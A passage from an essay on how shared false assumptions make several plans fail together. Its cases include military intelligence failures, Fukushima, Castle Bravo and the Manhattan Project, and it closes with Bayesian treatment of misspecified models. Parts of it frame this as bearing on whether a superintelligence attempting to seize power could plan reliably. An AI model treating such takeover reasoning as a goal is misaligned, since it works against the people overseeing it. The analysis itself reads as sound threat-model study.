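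Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have worked despite the FSB's misjudgment if the Russians had carried it out competently. They attach more importance to the lack of any evidence that the planners had considered what would happen if a key assumption were wrong. The plan had no fallback, and no points at which commanders would decide whether to change course. On that reading, Russia could have survived the shared false belief, but suffered so badly because it had prepared no alternative.

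The CIA's and Russia's planners both relied heavily on shock, and so did Ukraine's in 2023. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) write in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* that Ukrainian planners hoped shock would make Russian troops break, as it had around Kharkiv. The planners also spread their forces over several lines of attack, which took ammunition and support away from the main one. Extra routes that compete for the same supplies can therefore weaken a plan even before a shared assumption fails.

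Earlier successes seem to have encouraged both beliefs about the war in Ukraine. Russian planners remembered taking Crimea in 2014, when Ukraine's military leaders refused to order their air defences to fire, and Ukrainian planners remembered their success at Kharkiv. In each case, people had behaved as the planners hoped, but in circumstances that did not last.

### Did anyone have the right view?

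If someone inside an organisation sees the mistake and nobody listens, we learn more from the failure about the organisation than about how predictable people are. A better reasoner with the same information might have avoided it. If nobody could reasonably have known, the failure is evidence of a limit that even a much better planner might face.

The Bay of Pigs belongs mostly to the first kind. As early as June 1960, the CIA told the National Security Council that groups willing to resist Castro had not yet emerged in strength. Before the landing, the latest intelligence studies were a clear warning that the operation needed a calm reappraisal. But the people running it were exhausted and in a hurry, the exiles were growing restless, and the agency did not ask its best uninvolved staff to review the plan. The planners could have seen the problem by taking the agency's own reports seriously,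 without any unusual insight into Cuban society, but they also had to be willing to cancel.

In 1973 the fault was also largely organisational. Only one body in Israel assessed intelligence, so the Chief of Staff, the ministers and the cabinet all received the same estimate. The commission described the intelligence director, Eliyahu Zeira, as intellectually outstanding but too ready to act as the final judge. His deputy, Arye Shalev, testified that he had been willing to reconsider the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his assessments had never departed from it.

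Cleverness and a sincere belief in one's own open-mindedness were evidently not enough, which is a reason not to assume that a more intelligent planner would be safe. It is less clear that anyone could have been certain of the attack. At least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about it two days beforehand, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, so spying on most of them would have revealed nothing about it. A source described in an Israel State Archives record put the chance of an attack on 6 October at 99%, leaving 1% because Egypt's president could still change his mind. Egypt's final decision was hard to learn, and perhaps not quite final, but its readiness to attack was easy to see.

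For Iraq, there is strong evidence that planners neglected warnings. A month before the invasion, Conrad Crane and Andrew Terrill of the US Army War College warned that breaking up the Iraqi army could destroy one of the few forces for unity in the country. Britain's official inquiry into the war, led by Sir John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that the dangers could be seen without hindsight, because officials had identified the risk of internal strife before the invasion. That risk was reason enough to prepare for disorder, even if nobody foresaw that the police would vanish within days.

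Ukraine is the hardest of the four to classify. Senior Russian intelligence officials advised waiting until the summer of 2022 because the political crisis the plan required had not developed. According to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, the head of the foreign intelligence service asked President Putin for a delay and Putin refused. The advice was sounder than the decision, but it was not based on the view that Ukrainians would fight whatever Russia did. The officials may have thought that a few more months of subversion would be enough.

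Doubts also did not easily reach senior officials. Russian spies had told their superiors that the network in Ukraine would actively support an invasion, and *The Washington Post*'s *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) quotes the RUSI researchers on a "systemic problem" of overreporting successes and hiding weaknesses. The belief also had intellectual roots. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion*, a commentary from the British defence institute that employs several of these researchers, describes Russian military authors who attributed upheavals in smaller states to large powers and left out the people who lived there.

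Yet outsiders with none of those incentives made a similar mistake. Cohen and O'Brien (2024) point out in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that Western agencies had detected signs of a possible attack from late 2021, while many people in Kyiv struggled to believe that Russia would invade. But Western experts, they write, greatly overrated Russia's army, dismissed the chance of effective Ukrainian resistance and expected a quick result, often with great confidence. Bad reporting inside one government cannot be the whole explanation for an error shared by rival groups of experts with different loyalties. They may all have relied too heavily on things that are easy to count, such as tanks, and too little on whether soldiers would fight. Or combat may be very hard to predict before it starts.

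After a disaster, investigators look for someone who predicted it, but finding that person can mislead them because somebody in a large government will have predicted almost any outcome. They need to ask whether the evidence at the time favoured the dissenter. It clearly did for Cuba, and it did for Israel by the last days before the war. Iraq's planners had at least enough evidence to prepare for disorder. The answer is much less clear for Ukraine, which makes it the best of the four cases for the view that people can surprise even a very capable planner.

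### Failures get inquiries

All four cases are well documented because they went badly. Governments rarely appoint a commission to find out which of their beliefs were false after a campaign they won. Dulles ordered Kirkpatrick's investigation three days after the landing had failed, and Israel's cabinet set up its commission six weeks after the surprise attack.

This selection makes false beliefs look more dangerous than they are. Suppose 100 campaigns rest on a false central assumption, and 20 of them fail as a result. If inquiries examine only those 20, their readers will conclude that a false assumption always brings disaster, when it did so in one case out of five. The four cases show that misreading people can make several plans fail together, but they are not enough to estimate w, the chance that a shared assumption is false, or how often a false one makes plans fail.

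Ukraine's defence of Kyiv is an example from the other 80. Russia deceived the Ukrainians about where its main blow would fall, one of the most important things for a defender to know, and drew their forces away from the capital. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that the Russians north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one, but the Ukrainians still held the city.

Ukraine survived partly because some of its preparations did not depend on knowing where the main attack would come. It had dispersed its ammunition, aircraft and air defences, so they escaped the first wave of missiles, while Russia struck 75% of fixed defence sites within 48 hours. Two artillery brigades could mass their fire against the advance on Kyiv. Eight years of fighting in the east had given many Ukrainians military experience, and officers at every level had thought about what they would do if Russia attacked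 again.

They were also lucky that the secrecy behind Russia's successful deception had left its own troops unprepared. A competent force with the same advantage in numbers might have taken the city.

Israel recovered in 1973 for somewhat similar reasons. Prime Minister Golda Meir ordered full mobilisation on the morning of the attack, and the army called up its reserves faster than it ever had. The Agranat Commission credited the recovery to that speed, to commanders who improvised and to the army's sound basic organisation. It also recorded the heavy casualties that the mistake had caused. The reserve system had relied on a promise of warning that proved false, but it still worked with only a few hours' notice.

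In both of those cases, the side that recovered was defending and could fall back into its own country while it adjusted. An attacker who needs surprise may have no such room to adjust. But Russia had considerable success in southern Ukraine with the same plan and the same false belief. Its forces moved quickly there, many of Ukraine's older air defence systems were less mobile and easier to suppress, and local officials and commanders were more often persuaded not to resist. The population did not welcome the invaders, but once Russian troops held the ground, they found enough collaborators to control it.

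## What if the shared mistake is about the physical world?

In March 2011 a tsunami stopped 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The station's engineers had prepared for a much smaller wave. Their mistake was about the physical world, unlike that of the planners in Cuba and Ukraine, who had misjudged how people would behave.

### Twelve generators out of thirteen

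The earthquake struck at 2:46 in the afternoon and cut off the station's outside power. The generators started and supplied what the reactors needed, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the company that ran the station. The tsunami arrived about forty minutes later. *Factors of the Accident*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives the flood height as 14 to 15 metres above sea level, on a site about 10 metres high. Engineers had designed the station to withstand a wave of 5.7 metres, according to the American Nuclear Society.

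An equipment list from ICTP, a physics institute in Italy, shows two generators for each of Units 1 to 5 and three for Unit 6. Most of them needed seawater for cooling, and TEPCO records that the pumps that supplied it stood only 4 metres above sea level. Much of the switchgear, which carries power from the generators to other equipment, was in basements. The same water could therefore stop a generator by flooding the machine, its cooling pumps or its switchgear.

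Three of the generators, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, were cooled by air and didn't need the pumps. This diversity was useful, but it removed only one of the three weaknesses. Unit 2's air-cooled generator stood on a ground floor, but its switchgear was in the basement below, where the flood reached it. Unit 4's failed in the same way. Unit 6 stood on ground 3 metres higher than Units 1 to 4, so the water there was shallower, and its air-cooled generator and switchgear kept working. That generator alone supplied enough power to keep the reactors at both Units 5 and 6 cool. Those reactors needed less cooling than the ones at Units 1, 2 and 3 because they were already shut down for inspection when the earthquake struck. The reactors at Units 1, 2 and 3 had been running, and they melted down.

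The generator at Unit 6 survived because it depended on fewer things near the shore, not because someone had foreseen a 14-metre wave. The same tsunami hit three other nuclear stations, and the American Nuclear Society's figures show that other things besides an accurate forecast could protect a station.

| Station | Wave planned for | Wave in 2011 | Height of the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 5 and 6 | 5.7 m | 14 to 15 m | 13 m |
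| Fukushima Daini | 5.2 m | 6.5 to 7 m | 12 m |
| Tokai Daini | 4.9 m | 5.0 to 5.4 m | 6.1 to 8.0 m |
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 13.8 m |

Only Onagawa's planners had expected a wave as high as the one that came. The forecasts for Fukushima Daini and Tokai Daini were too low, but the main buildings there stood on ground the wave didn't reach. The pumps at the shore were more exposed.

TEPCO could have found the mistake at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a large earthquake on a nearby stretch of the ocean trench could send water up to 15.7 metres high onto the site. The company treated the result as hypothetical, asked an engineering society to study the question, and did not raise its defences in the meantime. If it had taken the calculation more seriously, it might have moved some switchgear upstairs.

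### Three safety margins on one picture

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons (equal to 15 million tons of TNT), although its planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Ord and colleagues use the test as an example of a model failure. They say the designers understood the theory, but their model of the explosion left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

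Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for a US defence agency, dispute the common conclusion that the safety arrangements failed because they all rested on this one low estimate. The designers' best estimate was far too low, but eleven days before the test they also told the task force that the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. The task force's policy was to protect equipment against the most likely yield and people against the highest possible one. The scientific commander, William Ogle, had used a figure even higher than 15 megatons to set the distances that aircraft had to keep. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

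The planners were also cautious about fallout. Past experience suggested that dangerous fallout would last about six hours, but they allowed for twelve. They counted particles as small as 70 micrometres across, whereas earlier studies had stopped at 100, and this change alone doubled the area they marked as dangerous. They also widened the expected path of the fallout by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10.

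These margins were all added to the same picture of the cloud. The planners expected the dangerous debris to come from a column 15 miles across, below the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about ten miles up in the tropics. They thought anything carried higher would stay up long enough to scatter and lose most of its radioactivity. Instead, the top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles wide, and coarse grains of pulverised coral fell out of it quickly. Potentially lethal fallout began to reach the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

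Extending the forecast danger area outwards by 40 miles would have put Rongelap and the neighbouring atoll of Rongerik inside it. The planners had made generous allowances, but only for quantities they knew to be uncertain, and the width of the cloud was not one of them.

Their picture of the cloud came partly from a 1952 test, after which monitoring teams could account for only about 5% of the debris. The stratosphere might have trapped the rest, or there might have been heavy fallout on the open sea, where nobody yet had a good way to measure it. As with the Egyptian exercises in 1973, the evidence did little to show whether the comforting explanation or the dangerous one was right.

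The task force's weather officer thought the trapping theory was strong enough to justify relaxing the rule that high winds must blow away from the inhabited islands, but his superiors kept the rule because nobody had proved the theory. They added no new precaution, however, because they also reasoned that debris falling from the stratosphere would take more than twelve hours to come down and would be too weak by then to matter.

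A second way of predicting the fallout was also falsely reassuring. Months before the test, a Navy laboratory scaled up measurements from a small explosion in the Nevada desert and predicted that the inhabited atolls would be well outside the danger area. When scientists repeated the scaling after the test with Bravo's real yield, the result still put the atolls outside it. The planners had put little trust in this method, since Bravo was more than 13,000 times as powerful as the Nevada explosion and went off over wet coral instead of dry soil.

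Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the high yield did not in itself cause the fallout on the islands, because a bomb of the expected size would also have made a huge cloud. They cite a later 7-megaton test whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. Bravo's was 75 miles wide by then, so I would not treat the two as nearly equal, and a smaller yield might have meant lower doses.

The two authors worked for a weapons laboratory and a defence agency, which is a reason for caution, but their account of where the fallout came from agrees with photographs of the cloud and with measurements at sea after another test in the series.

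### A second design already under way

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, also ran into unexpected physics, but it had another route that still worked. In May 1942 its scientific leaders reviewed five ways to produce the material for a bomb. They couldn't tell which would succeed, so they recommended pursuing all five. They later dropped or cut back some and added another.

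The project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos divided its effort less evenly. In 1943 most of its work on plutonium went into the gun design. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer explored an alternative, implosion, which many of his colleagues thought unpromising. Implosion gained support that autumn after the mathematician John von Neumann took an interest.

Plans for the plutonium gun relied on measurements of tiny early samples. Only a reactor could supply enough plutonium. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured the first reactor-made plutonium and found that it differed from the early samples in a way that ruled the gun out. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, abandoned the plutonium gun in July and reorganised the laboratory around implosion in August. The new design passed its first test in July 1945.

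Implosion's supporters had started work on it for reasons unrelated to Segrè's result, including the hope that it would need less of the scarce material. The result was not a complete surprise, because the chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned in 1943 that plutonium from a reactor might cause this kind of trouble, but the laboratory had continued with the gun. Implosion helped because it did not depend on the belief that turned out to be false. Planners can therefore protect themselves from a mistake they haven't identified, provided their plans depend on different assumptions.

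The laboratory also learned of its mistake more than a year before it needed a finished weapon, and it had the staff and money to change course. Every route still relied on some of the same beliefs, including that a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction was possible. If that had been false, no variety of designs would have helped. The project tested this belief in December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced such a reaction.

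Historians remember the Manhattan Project because it worked, so using it as an example creates the opposite bias to relying on official disaster inquiries, which examine only failures. A wartime laboratory whose second design had failed along with its first would be much less famous.

### When exact calculation is out of reach

The planners at Fukushima and Bikini were wrong about facts. A planner that knew every relevant law of physics could still make the same mistake in many designs, because it cannot do the calculations exactly. A computational physicist made this argument in 2023 against the idea that a superintelligence could design new technology by thought alone and have it work the first time.

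The example was the band gap. Electrons in a solid can have only certain energies, and many materials have a range of energies that no electron can have. The band gap is the width of that range, measured in electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to single electrons. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it too.

In principle, anyone can calculate a band gap from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. The difficulty is that every electron affects every other, so the calculation has to cover all their possible positions together:

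1. Divide space into a grid with K points in each of its three directions. One electron then has K^3 possible positions.
2. N electrons together have K^(3N) possible arrangements.
3. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons. Even with only ten grid points in each direction, that gives 10^84 arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

So physicists use approximations. The most popular method, density functional theory, tracks the overall density of electrons instead of every arrangement, and it has to estimate how the electrons affect one another. The simplest common estimate, the local density approximation, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud. It is fast, but it typically underestimates band gaps, often by a factor of two or more. For silicon, it gives about 0.5 electronvolts, while the real gap is about 1.1.

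Suppose an engineer wants a red LED, which needs a gap of about 1.9 electronvolts. She uses this approximation to pick twenty quite different materials, so that she still has one that works if nineteen fail. If the real gaps are about twice what she calculated, all twenty will give off invisible ultraviolet light. She picked them all using the same method, and its errors mostly go in the same direction.

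A more accurate method, called GW, costs far more computing time. When the number of electrons rises tenfold, the work grows about a thousandfold for the local density approximation and ten-thousandfold for GW. The physicist gave these rough times for a computer with 128 processor cores:

| Electrons in the calculation | Local density approximation | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
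| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

GW also makes errors. In one comparison with experiment, a full version missed the band gap of calcium oxide by 7%, diamond by 8% and zinc oxide by 11%. The physicist concluded that no practical method could guarantee an answer within 1% for every material. Even an exact solution would describe an ideal crystal, whereas a real piece of silicon has impurities that the planner may not know about.

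This is a good argument against assuming that enough intelligence makes any calculation possible, but it doesn't show that the errors would ruin a careful planner's designs. The local density approximation misleads only people who don't know that it tends to make band gaps too small, and physicists have known this for decades. They can correct for the bias, or compare the result with a method such as Hartree–Fock, which usually makes band gaps too large. The two results give the engineer a range that probably contains the true gap, and she could choose a device that works anywhere in that range.

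It is also unknown how accurate a practical method could become. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that, on standard assumptions, even a quantum computer could not efficiently compute a fully general, exact version of density functional theory. But their proof is about the hardest cases, and a planner can often choose materials that are easier to calculate. The physicist also left open whether machine learning or quantum computers would reduce the errors.

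### What machine learning and automated laboratories changed

Some of that narrowing had happened by 2025. Many machine-learned models of materials are trained on the results of density functional theory, and they run much faster than the original calculations but are no more accurate. Google DeepMind's GNoME system (2023) predicted the energies of crystals to within about 0.011 electronvolts per atom, and DeepMind used it to list 381,000 new crystals that should be stable. That error figure measures agreement with density functional calculations, not with real crystals, so a model that reproduces the calculations perfectly also reproduces any bias they share.

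On Matbench, a public set of tests for such models, the best models predicted calculated band gaps with an average error of about 0.16 electronvolts and measured band gaps with an average error of about 0.3. The test on measured band gaps was also harder because the models had only each material's chemical formula, not its structure.

Another approach is to improve the approximation itself. In 2025 Microsoft researchers described Skala, a machine-learned replacement for the estimated part of density functional theory, trained on more accurate calculations that take much more computing power. Its average error for the energy needed to pull small molecules apart was about one kilocalorie per mole, roughly the accuracy chemists want for predicting experiments. This reduces the shared error at its source, but the result is for molecules and doesn't show how well anyone can predict the band gaps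 of solids.

Microsoft's MatterGen, also published in 2025, designs crystals with requested properties. Researchers asked it for a material with a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to squeezing, of 200 gigapascals. They made one of its designs and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. Whether a material that far off is still usable depends on the application.

Automated laboratories can find such errors faster, but they can also repeat them. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, heat and analyse powders, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In 2024 the chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued that none of the compounds was new. The calculations used to choose the targets had put each kind of metal atom in its own fixed position, but in real materials the atoms often mix at random. The chemists thought that about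 two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds with mixed atoms. If they are right, one simplification misled the researchers about dozens of materials, and the automatic analysis didn't catch it.

Investment in this kind of work has continued. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. Both developments weaken the claim that a planner's calculations must be badly wrong, but the laboratories are also evidence that people with the best calculations still want to check them. This doesn't settle how much checking a planner in a hurry would have time for.

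### Why chaos is a different problem

Better approximations would not remove the limit set by chaos, which Heninger and Johnson describe in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. If an error in a chaotic system starts at size d and doubles every T days, it grows to d × 2^(t/T) after t days.

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they are about a thousand times their original size. That takes ten doublings, or 20 days. A forecaster who makes her first measurements a thousand times more precise gains only another 20 days, and to gain 20 more she must improve them a thousandfold again. Eventually the remaining uncertainty is at the scale of atoms, where quantum mechanics makes it impossible to remove. Extra intelligence could help her measure and calculate better, but with diminishing returns.

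Heninger and Johnson add that chaos leaves some things predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next spring, but climate records show roughly how many wet days to expect. In some chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson's doubts about predicting human behaviour rest partly on evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole.

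One commenter on their post replies that an intelligent planner would look for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Another takes up the post's example of pinball, in which tiny differences in a bounce soon send the ball somewhere else entirely. An expert player keeps the ball where her flippers can control it and avoids the parts of the table where they can't, instead of calculating every bounce.

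The reply works well against chaos, but only if the player keeps watching the ball and using the flippers. A third commenter points out that steering a chaotic system takes continual intervention, and that a controller who loses contact with it soon loses control. A planner that acts once and then hides would not be able to keep intervening.

The reply helps much less against a wrong model. A forecaster who understands chaos can allow for it, like the person who packs for rain, and her errors tend to scatter, too warm one month and too cold the next. Someone with a wrong model may give a narrow range with great confidence, and his errors may all go in the same direction, as they do with calculated band gaps. One good measurement can expose a wrong model, as Segrè's did in 1944, but each new measurement of a chaotic system is useful only for a while.

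A planner can also be wrong about chaos, the way small differences can grow into large ones. In 1953 a Navy weather officer suggested that hydrogen bombs might set off typhoons. Kunkle and Ristvet quote the physicist B. J. Mason, who rejected the idea in 1955 and said it was a misconception that slight disturbances in the atmosphere would usually grow rapidly. He was right that no bomb had started a typhoon. But from 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that small differences in the atmosphere's starting state can grow until they change the whole forecast. Anyone who had trusted Mason's view and planned around a detailed forecast for the following month would have been relying on a prediction that no one could make.

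So a planner has to know which things it cannot predict to avoid relying on them. The Castle Bravo planners knew that the lower winds were uncertain. At the midnight briefing before the test, the forecast for those winds was light and variable, so the planners assumed the worst case, a 10-knot wind blowing towards Rongelap. They calculated that it would not carry fallout as far as the island, and Kunkle and Ristvet think they were right. The fallout that reached Rongelap came from a higher part of the cloud, whose size the planners thought they knew.

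## Can one planner spread its bets across different pictures of the world?

The Castle Bravo planners could have tested their precautions against two pictures of the fallout cloud, one narrow and one wide. Planners do this because of model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether their world model is right, as distinct from doubt about outcomes within that model. A planner that acts on this doubt can prepare for several incompatible versions of the world at once, but it has much more trouble preparing for versions it has not thought of.

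### Averaging over several models

A beekeeper has lost a third of her colonies since spring. She thinks there is a 60% chance that mites are killing them, a 30% chance that the cause is a pesticide from the next farm, and a 10% chance that it is hunger. Planners who work this way are called Bayesians, after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem gives the rule for updating such probabilities when new evidence comes in.

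She can afford two of the four remedies. The table gives the chance that each remedy would stop the losses under each explanation. The last column averages these chances, weighted by each explanation's probability.

| Remedy | Mites (60%) | Pesticide (30%) | Hunger (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mite strips | 80% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Acid vapour against mites | 70% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Moving the hives | 0% | 80% | 0% | 24% |
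| Sugar syrup | 0% | 0% | 90% | 9% |

The strips and the vapour are the two best remedies when used alone. If mites are to blame and the two work independently, together they have a 94% chance of saving her colonies. But they do nothing under the other explanations, so their overall chance is only 56.4%. Combining the strips with moving the hives raises that to 72%. Even strips and syrup have a 57% chance, so syrup adds slightly more to the strips than the vapour does.

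The beekeeper arrived at model diversity without being told to look for it, simply by choosing the pair with the best average. The farmer chose the rainwater tank using the same arithmetic, and a superintelligence could use it too. This weakens the reply to the argument from many routes, because a single world model can contain several incompatible accounts of how things work, and routes that suit different accounts need not fail together.

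How much she hedges depends on her probabilities. Once she has the strips, moving the hives is a better second step than another mite treatment only if she thinks the pesticide is at least 17.5% as likely as the mites. If she gave the mites 97% and the pesticide 2%, she would buy both mite treatments, which would score 91%, compared with 79% for strips and a move. An overconfident planner can therefore do every calculation correctly and still end up with only tactical diversity. Her calculation also can't account for a virus, because her table has no column for one.

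### When every model on the list is false

Statisticians call it misspecification when none of the models a planner considers is true. More evidence may then make the planner more certain of something false.

Suppose a courier crosses a river by a drawbridge and wants to know how often he will find it raised. He considers only two possibilities, an old winter schedule that would block 30% of his trips and a summer schedule that would block 90%. He thinks they are equally likely. The harbour has in fact changed its traffic, and the bridge now blocks 60% of his trips, each independently of the others. Over 100 trips he finds it raised 60 times, which is what he should typically see. He compares his two models like this:

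1. If the rate is 30%, the probability of his exact record is 0.3^60 × 0.7^40.
2. If the rate is 90%, it is 0.9^60 × 0.1^40.
3. Dividing one by the other gives (1/3)^60 × 7^40, or about 150,000.

He now favours the winter schedule by 150,000 to 1. Both rates are wrong by 30 percentage points, but under the summer schedule he should rarely find the bridge lowered, and he found it lowered 40 times.

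Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a Bayesian's belief ends up confined to a set of models that depends on the truth and on which models he started with. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for much richer families of models that belief gathers around the ones with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how badly a model predicts. It is the logarithm of an observation's true probability minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, averaged over observations. The divergence is 0.192 for the courier's 30% model and 0.311 for his 90% model. The difference of 0.119 builds up with every trip, and after 100 trips it produces the odds of 150,000 to 1 in favor of the 30% model, even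 though both models are false.

Learning has made the courier's forecast worse. Before his first trip, the average of his two models was 60%, the correct figure. After 100 trips, he forecasts 30%. If he plans to retry an hour later whenever the bridge blocks him, he will expect both attempts to fail 9% of the time, but they will fail 36% of the time. Before he had any data, he would have expected both to fail 45% of the time, which is too high but errs on the side of caution.

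Sometimes belief never settles. Suppose the true rate is 50% and the courier considers only 30% and 70%, which are equally far from the truth. If he finds the bridge raised 55 times in 100, he will favour 70% by about 4,800 to 1. If he finds it raised 45 times, he will favour 30% by the same odds. Chance alone often produces either count, so as the trips go on he will swing between being nearly certain of 30% and nearly certain of 70%.

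A planner's actions can add to the difficulty because they affect what evidence it gets. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners who act on a false model while updating it, and note that the learners' actions sometimes never settle down. A learner may also settle too early. If the courier decides the bridge is hopeless and takes the ferry, he will learn nothing more about the bridge.

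### What a check can reveal

The courier could have caught his mistake by comparing each model with the data instead of with the other model. If the rate were 30%, he should have found the bridge raised about 30 times, with a standard deviation of 4.6. His count of 60 is more than six standard deviations too high for that rate and ten standard deviations too low for the summer schedule. Both models are therefore almost certainly wrong.

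In this case he might adopt the observed rate of 60%, and he would be right. But a count of 60 also fits a harbour that follows each of the two schedules in half the weeks. His second attempt would then be worth less than he thinks, because two trips an hour apart would nearly always fall under the same schedule and would both fail 45% of the time, not 36%. He learns from the check that he needs a new model but not which one, and how much he values his backup depends on which one he picks.

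Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, give a similar example. A food inspector assumes that 1% of dishes from a careful kitchen carry salmonella and 20% from a careless one. She tests five dishes and all are positive. If she considered the two kinds of kitchen equally likely at first, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as likely as the careful one. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives out of five only about once in 3,000 times. This makes her wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, a possibility she had not considered.

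### Leaving room for something else

The inspector might have started with a third possibility, that the truth was something she had not thought of. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with the philosopher Abner Shimony, whom they credit with suggesting in 1970 that people should include it without giving it a definite probability. In their scheme, the catch-all has some probability above zero, but nobody can say how much, or how likely it makes any particular evidence. When somebody thinks of a new theory, she takes its probability from the catch-all and keeps the ratios between the older theories' probabilities the same. The inspector can then count her five positives in favour of contaminated strips, even though she thought of contamination only after seeing them.

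The drawback is that she can no longer calculate how likely any theory is overall. She still knows that the careless kitchen is three million times as likely as the careful one, but she can't say whether its probability is 90% or 1%, and knowing that would help someone decide whether to close the restaurant.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies another drawback. An ordinary Bayesian whose list includes the truth is assured that her forecasts will eventually match it, but she loses that assurance if she uses the scheme with a catch-all. People can always invent another theory that fits the past perfectly and predicts the future badly, and an endless stream of these may keep her from settling on the truth. The paper restores a version of the assurance by giving new theories no special credit for evidence that came before them. Under that rule, the inspector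 would have to open a fresh packet of strips and test more dishes, which is sensible but takes time that a planner may not have.

A planner that wants a number for the catch-all can look at how often things have surprised it before. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyses a family of rules for this that statisticians and biologists have used to estimate how likely the next specimen is to belong to an unknown species. If a planner has seen T cases, and k of them were the first of their kind, the chance that the next one is new is

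(αk + θ) / (T + θ)

Here θ reflects how much novelty the planner expected at the outset, and α (at least 0 and less than 1) reflects how much each past novelty raises the planner's expectation of more. Setting α to 0 and θ to 1 gives what is probably the oldest such rule, which Augustus De Morgan published in 1838.

Suppose a planner has studied 50 failed schemes and found 12 different causes of failure. By De Morgan's rule, the chance that the next failure will have a new cause is 1 in 51, or 2%. If α is 0.5 instead of 0, the chance is 14%. If the 50 schemes had failed from 40 different causes, De Morgan's rule would still give 2%, while an α of 0.5 would give 41%. So the planner's choice of α matters as much as its record. These rules also assume that all the cases come about in much the same way, so their order doesn't matter, but an AI's first attempt to seize power would not be much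 like the cases it had studied.

Even a good estimate might not change what the planner does. Suppose the beekeeper gives a 20% chance to causes she hasn't thought of, and none of her four remedies would work against them. The score of every pair falls by a fifth. Strips plus moving the hives drops from 72% to 57.6%, and strips plus vapour drops from 56.4% to 45.1%. She chooses the same two remedies as before, with less confidence. A catch-all can change her choice only if some of her options do better than others when something unexpected happens.

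*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) offers a theory of such choices. In its example, a patient can take a medicine that doctors have used for years or a new one that did better in tests but might have side effects nobody can yet describe. The theory gives "none of the above", meaning an outcome nobody can yet describe, both a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good or bad an outcome would be. Suppose the old medicine works 70% of the time. The new one has a 5% chance of some unforeseen effect, and otherwise works 80% of the time. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the old medicine scores 0.7, and the new one scores 0.76 plus 0.05 times the utility of the unforeseen effect. The patient should stay with the old medicine if she rates that effect below −1.2, meaning it is worse than failure by more than 1.2 times the difference between failure and success.

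Their theory therefore gives a planner a reason to prefer well-tried methods without naming what might go wrong with the new ones. But the planner has to supply both numbers, and the theory allows a patient either to fear the unknown or to welcome it.

### Changing beliefs after a discovery

The same two economists had earlier studied what people should believe once they discover a possibility they had missed. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, mention French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred mosquitoes, and nobody at the time knew that mosquitoes carried yellow fever.

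Their rule is to shrink all the old probabilities by the same proportion to make room for the new possibility. If the beekeeper hears about a virus and gives it 20%, her old figures of 60%, 30% and 10% become 48%, 24% and 8%. She doesn't have to start over, and mites are still twice as likely as the pesticide.

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, notes that the rule doesn't settle how much probability the new possibility should get. He also asks why anyone should keep the old ratios after learning that the thinking behind them was incomplete. If the beekeeper suspected mites because of a test and then learns that such tests give false alarms, the mite explanation should lose a larger share of its probability than the pesticide explanation.

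A little doubt can also have odd effects if a planner acts only on its most likely set of beliefs. Suppose it gives 90% to one set and 10% to another. After a discovery, the first set might split into ten versions with 9% each, while the second stays whole and keeps its 10%. The planner would then act on the second set, which it had thought nine times less likely than the first. Averaging over all the versions would avoid this switch.

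### A list with everything on it

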